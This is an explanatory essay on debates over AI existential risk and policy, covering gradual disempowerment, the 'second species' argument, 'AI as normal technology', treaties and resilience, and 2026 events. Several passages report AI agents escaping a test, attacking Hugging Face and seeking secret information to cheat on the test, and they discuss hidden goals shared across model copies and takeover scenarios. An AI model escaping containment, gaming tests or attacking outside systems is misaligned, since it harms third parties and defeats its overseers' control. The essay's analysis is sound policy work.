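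If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that did not. Wages now make up about 60% of the US economy, so most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence as customers. Strikes would achieve little, because employers could do without the strikers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could then use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people.

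Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford basic necessities. Every system involved might do exactly what its owner asked, so the argument does not depend on a single agent, or even on one with a final goal its developers did not intend. It still makes the strong assumption that AI can replace people in almost every role.

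In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related contrast between two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes an existential catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until another shock causes its permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

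Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different ending, in which the economy could keep growing and institutions could keep working, but no longer for people's benefit, so the danger might be harder to notice.

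The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may form political movements, demand new laws or refuse to use the technology. The expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before it arrives.

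Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people who resist in one area will face pressure from the others, as when a government that protects human jobs loses ground to countries that do not. This reply is strongest late in the process, when governments no longer depend on their citizens. Earlier, voters and workers still have a great deal of power, and they have often used it. Jedlička's objection therefore suggests that a smooth loss of human power is less likely, but it does not show that people would act in time.

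A gradual loss of control could also make a takeover easier. If companies, armies and government offices had already handed most of their decisions to AI, a hostile system would have much less left to seize. Those institutions might all use copies of the same model. If training had given the model a hidden goal that all its copies shared, the copies would be one agent by Bostrom's way of counting, even though they would look like separate systems with different owners and tasks.

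## How the "separate species" framing shapes policy

Governments have to make rules for AI while researchers still disagree about whether it will act as an agent, and the comparisons people use affect which rules seem sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor object that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as "akin to a separate species", meaning a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. Their footnote cites Bostrom's 2012 paper and 2014 book, along with a 2023 statement by OpenAI's leaders on governing superintelligence.

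Optimists imagine AI curing diseases and running the economy, while pessimists imagine it taking over. In both visions, AI determines the future and people live with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because people decide what to build, where to use it and when to stop. They offer "normal technology" both as a description of AI and as advice about how to treat it. Someone could accept the description of today's systems and still want to prepare for future AI that doesn't fit it.

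### The gorilla comparison

Bostrom compared people to gorillas in *Superintelligence*. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, our survival might depend on the machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

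In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the reasoning as a "second species" argument:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

These steps include every assumption of the single-agent model except that there is only one such system. A species has many members, so the comparison works just as well for a large population of AI systems.

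The gorilla comparison is most useful for the fourth step. People have brought gorillas close to extinction mainly by hunting them and clearing their forests. Few of those people wanted gorillas to die out, but the large difference in power was enough. The comparison supports the second and third steps much less. Humans have goals of their own because of how they evolved, and training might not have the same effect on machines.

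Gorillas also had no say in how humans turned out. People have several advantages over AI that gorillas never had over us, though none of them guarantees control:

| Difference | How it helps people | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| People design and train AI | They can choose what to reward, and test the result | Training can produce goals that nobody chose |
| AI did not evolve to survive | It need not fear death or want offspring | Many goals are easier to achieve if the system stays on |
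| People can copy AI | They can test the same model thousands of times | Copies can share a fault or a hidden goal |
| People own AI | Owners can switch it off, and courts can hold them responsible | Owners may make more money by leaving it on |

The ability to copy AI has already proved useful. Anthropic used it to replay its models' break-ins with one detail changed at a time, which nobody could do with a human burglar or a rival species.

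The first row is more contentious. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as an intellect that people do not fully understand. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he thinks developers grow such systems rather than build them. He also argues that, because this process is so unlike human evolution, nobody should assume the result will share human morality.

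Pachocki argues that a machine with no evolutionary past might have no instinct for self-preservation, but might also have none for compassion. This argument is closer than the gorilla comparison to Bostrom's 2012 paper, which warns against anthropomorphism. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to treating AI as a humanlike intelligence therefore doesn't apply to part of Pachocki's argument, but their objection to treating it as a highly autonomous agent applies to all of it.

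### AI as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans offer a rival comparison in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They group large AI models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, reflects what thousands of farmers and buyers know, although none of them knows all of it. Similarly, someone who asks a language model how to fix a dripping tap benefits from what many plumbers have written.

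If language models are best compared to cultural technologies such as libraries, asking whether one is cleverer than a person makes little sense. It is more useful to ask whose writing the model draws on, what it leaves out, and who profits. Earlier cultural technologies raised similar questions, and societies responded with new institutions. Printing, for example, made it easier to spread falsehoods as well as knowledge, and editors, libraries and libel laws helped people cope.

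The comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that works for days without supervision. Such an agent could break into a company's computers, which a library cannot do. Markets and bureaucracies are closer analogies because they can harm people without anyone intending it, and the argument about gradual disempowerment depends on that possibility.

The two comparisons are compatible. Farrell and colleagues explain where a model's abilities come from, while Ngo considers what would happen if a system with great abilities pursued its own goals. A model could learn everything it knows from human writing and still become such a system. But the persona experiments suggest that this writing would probably influence its goals, so it would be misleading to think of the model as an unrelated second species.

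### Limiting who can build AI

If the main danger is an agent that nobody can control, the obvious precaution is not to build it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty. Countries would gather the computer chips that could train more powerful AI and let international inspectors monitor them. To be safe, Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limit very low, so that nobody could own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI training more efficient. If a country refused to comply, the others would have to be willing to destroy its data centres.

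In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Developers could continue to work on less capable AI. However, a government could not enforce the ban without a way to recognise superintelligence before someone built it, so any practical rule would need a measurable substitute, such as the amount of computing power a company uses.

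Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, for measures that limit how many people or countries have powerful AI. Examples include licences for developers, controls on exporting chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They accept that these measures would be appealing, and perhaps necessary, if AI were going to become superintelligent. One reason for the appeal is that a government can monitor a few developers much more easily than thousands.

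### Preparing for harm

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do with AI, including terrorism, cyberwarfare and, most commonly, business practices that increase inequality. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to cope with harm when it happens. This requires acting in advance, but not predicting exactly what will go wrong.

In one of their examples, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly picking up cases that doctors already suspected. A treaty on advanced chips would not have prevented this, but independent tests in a few hospitals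 might have.

The same reasoning applies to deliberate harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that terrorists may use AI to help make biological weapons, but point out that terrorists could also use the internet. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment protects people in both cases. They expect AI that finds security flaws to help defenders more than attackers, as long as defenders can get it. They therefore recommend competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

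Building resilience takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough to allow it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost forty years after the first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, people can correct most mistakes before they become widespread.

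These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. The people most worried about superintelligence also think the danger will begin inside an AI company, where adoption has been much faster and slow adoption in hospitals and factories would matter little.

### How each approach could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think governments can simply combine the two approaches, because a measure that reduces one danger may increase the other:

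| Measure | If AI could become an uncontrollable agent | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence to build powerful models | Governments have fewer developers to watch | A few companies gain more power, and fewer outsiders can study the models |
| Encourage open-weight models | Anyone could run a dangerous system, and nobody could recall it | Competition increases, and more people can defend themselves with AI |
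| Have several competing regulators | A dangerous project could go to the weakest one | One regulator's mistake does less damage |

They also argue that nonproliferation makes societies fragile. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, a single flaw can affect all of them. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when computer worms spread quickly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on keeping powerful AI secret might also neglect its other defences, leaving it badly prepared if someone stole a model.

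One argument is that attempts to control AI centrally could give AI systems more power. Suppose a company doesn't trust its users and wants its chatbot to decide which requests are dangerous. The chatbot could judge a question about poisons more accurately if it could read the user's web history, so the company has a reason to give it access. Many such decisions would produce a system with more information, resources and independence, which is what people who fear superintelligence want to avoid.

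Yudkowsky and Soares object to the case for resilience on the grounds that a society cannot learn from its own extinction as it can from a failed sepsis tool. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should be ready to change course if the evidence changes. That would be difficult once open-weight models had been released, because people would keep the copies they had downloaded. A government could repeal a licensing law much more easily, though it might struggle to take power back from companies that had grown rich under it.

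The two sides also disagree about whether nonproliferation could work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the necessary knowledge is widespread and that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. This is a strong objection to controlling models that are a year or two old, but the most capable new ones still depend on enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Because cheaper training would make a treaty harder to enforce each year, Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict efficiency research as well as chips.

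The worry about concentrated power applies more strongly to licences than to a complete ban by treaty, because licensing leaves a few companies in control of AI that the treaty would forbid any company to build. But the treaty would need an international authority with extraordinary powers to inspect and punish, which people who distrust concentrated power also have reason to fear.

### Choosing under uncertainty

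A common way to choose between such policies is to estimate how likely each danger is and compare the expected harms. Suppose a licensing scheme would prevent 1,000 units of harm if a dangerous superintelligence is coming, and cause one unit of harm if it isn't. If p is the probability that it is coming, the scheme is worthwhile whenever

1,000p > 1 − p

This is true if p is greater than about 0.1%. Someone who put the probability at 1% would support the scheme, while someone who put it at 0.01% would oppose it.

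Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no comparable records for superintelligence and no precise model of how it might arise. People's estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The other numbers are just as uncertain. If licences made a catastrophe more likely by making societies fragile, the 1,000 units would count against the scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government needs to justify restricting people's freedom, and that a controversial belief about superintelligence is not enough.

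Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the calculation makes a guess look precise. But a government still has to make some judgement about the danger, because leaving AI development unrestricted is reasonable only if the danger is small or restrictions would not help. Their own solution is to prefer policies that would do good, or at least no harm, even if their assumptions turned out to be wrong.

### Measures that both sides accept

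Several policies meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements for developers, rules for reporting serious incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and more technical expertise in government. If a company reported that an agent had escaped from a test, for example, people who fear superintelligence could use the report to learn what the agent was trying to achieve, and people who see AI as a normal technology could use it to learn why the barriers failed.

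In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of their best-known opponents, who had written *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), does not settle the main disagreement. Their opponents still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change.

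They agreed about much of what would happen first. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to work mostly as a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does. They predicted that AI would reach the highest possible scores on most existing tests by 2028, but that until at least 2029 it would still fail at some routine tasks and be unsuitable where errors are unacceptable. The first year fitted this forecast well. By late 2026, AI systems had largely solved many of the older tests but still fell short on much of Epoch AI's everyday research.

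Both groups supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company. The last point is a concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that such an explosion will happen.

American states have begun to require some of these measures. The Paypers, a financial news site, described the main laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026):

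| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. California's law also protects whistleblowers. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

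None of these requirements depends on whether AI is an agent. They also leave open the hardest decision, which is whether to continue building more powerful systems. A company can publish a safety plan, report every incident on time and still build them. Someone who accepts Ngo's argument will think the laws are far too weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that further compromise is possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), at the think tank RAND, are more hopeful. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep real influence over their lives as they live alongside it, and if competing countries stay at peace long enough to arrange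 this. RAND's phrase "human-AI coexistence" suggests two parties sharing a world, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would be more likely to write about people who use AI and people it affects.

### The extinction warnings of September 2026

The disagreement became much more public in autumn 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no competitor would be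 as careful.

Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

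Hubinger's estimate is the kind of personal judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not rely on, but it was not unusual. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

Many people suspected a commercial motive. O'Sullivan argued in *Noema* in December 2025 that talk of superintelligence benefits the companies building AI. A company whose product might take over the world sounds valuable, and dramatic future dangers can distract from present harms. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report a related criticism, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate to raise their valuations and to encourage rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Both companies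 were preparing to sell shares to the public.

This is a poor explanation of Coxon's behaviour. Constantin reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, so he gave up money to issue the warning. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, but telling the public that your employer has no plan to prevent extinction is a risky way to promote it. VandeHei and Allen also found that people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private.

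The researchers' sincerity does not show that they were right. They had worked with models that the public had not seen, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also worked closely together and probably influenced one another, so several similar warnings from one company are weaker evidence than the same number from people who reached their conclusions independently. O'Sullivan's criticism is a better reason to examine who would benefit from a proposed rule than to ignore the danger.

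### Amodei's proposal to slow down

A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. His emphasis had changed since January, when *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticised people who thought about AI risk in a quasi-religious way and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. He still believed that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying dangerous AI with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

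Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI were doing three days of work for every day a human researcher worked. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

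People described the Hugging Face attack in very different ways. Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members attacked targets nobody had assigned and sacrificed themselves for the group. OpenAI said its system had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow goal by finding secret information that would help it cheat on the test. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), some researchers thought the word "rogue" made the system sound human unnecessarily, since it was pursuing a goal people had set.

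Each description suggests a different remedy. If the agents were a devoted collective, the natural response is to stop making such collectives more powerful until researchers know how to change their goals. If they were a badly contained tool, the company needs stronger barriers and better tests. The facts partly support both descriptions. The agents cooperated over a long series of actions, as the single-agent model predicts, but their purpose came from the test.

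Amodei's main argument for slowing down does not require the agents to have had a lasting goal of their own. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A group cheating on a test could do that as easily as one that wanted power. His case is therefore stronger than one that depends on the whole single-agent model, but it is also more limited, because better barriers might be enough to prevent such an attack.

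Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. In the United States, this might require an exemption from competition law.
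3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and to verify that everyone complied.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to take the first step, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right. Pachocki had already called for international coordination. According to Mowshowitz's summary of *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki said OpenAI would hold back from building larger systems where necessary but could not solve the problem alone.

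Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and leave the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth as much would soon apply for one and would be reluctant to offend a future employer.

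Someone can accept the danger and still make this criticism. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, and anyone who expected a hostile superintelligence would have even more reason to want evaluators whom a company could not influence. Amodei partly answered the objection in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation requiring outside evaluators, risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A legal requirement would make the evaluators harder to dismiss, but they would still need income that did not depend on the companies.

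Amodei's programme draws on both ways of thinking about AI. Audits and outside evaluators would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. The speed limits make most sense if self-improving AI could escape human control. He also wants to keep American export controls on China, a form of nonproliferation between countries. But he rejects a complete halt because he thinks AI has great benefits, people can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence nobody can control is equally dangerous whoever builds it.

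### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking the halt that Amodei had rejected. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models. They say the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups also allege in their complaint that developing superintelligence and self-improving AI is unlawful.

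The complaint combines two kinds of danger. The first is harm that has already happened, such as AI agents breaking into companies' systems. Courts deal with similar harms from other technologies and could order compensation or better safeguards. The second is a loss of control over AI that nobody could reverse. Only the second clearly calls for a complete halt, and it is much harder to prove in court.

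The groups support their case with the companies' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity. To show how openly company leaders discuss the risks, Swenson cites Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Musk's 2023 remark that AI could destroy civilisation. The lawsuit complicates the claim that such talk serves the companies, because a warning that impresses investors can also help someone who wants to shut the company down.

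Narayanan and Kapoor think that liability for harm suits AI better than assessing every risk in advance, but they warn that liability can discourage useful development and that the cause of a harm is often uncertain. The lawsuit would use the courts for something closer to nonproliferation. A victory would bind only the companies sued. Developers elsewhere, including those in China, could carry on, so anyone who believes that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal would still need a treaty.
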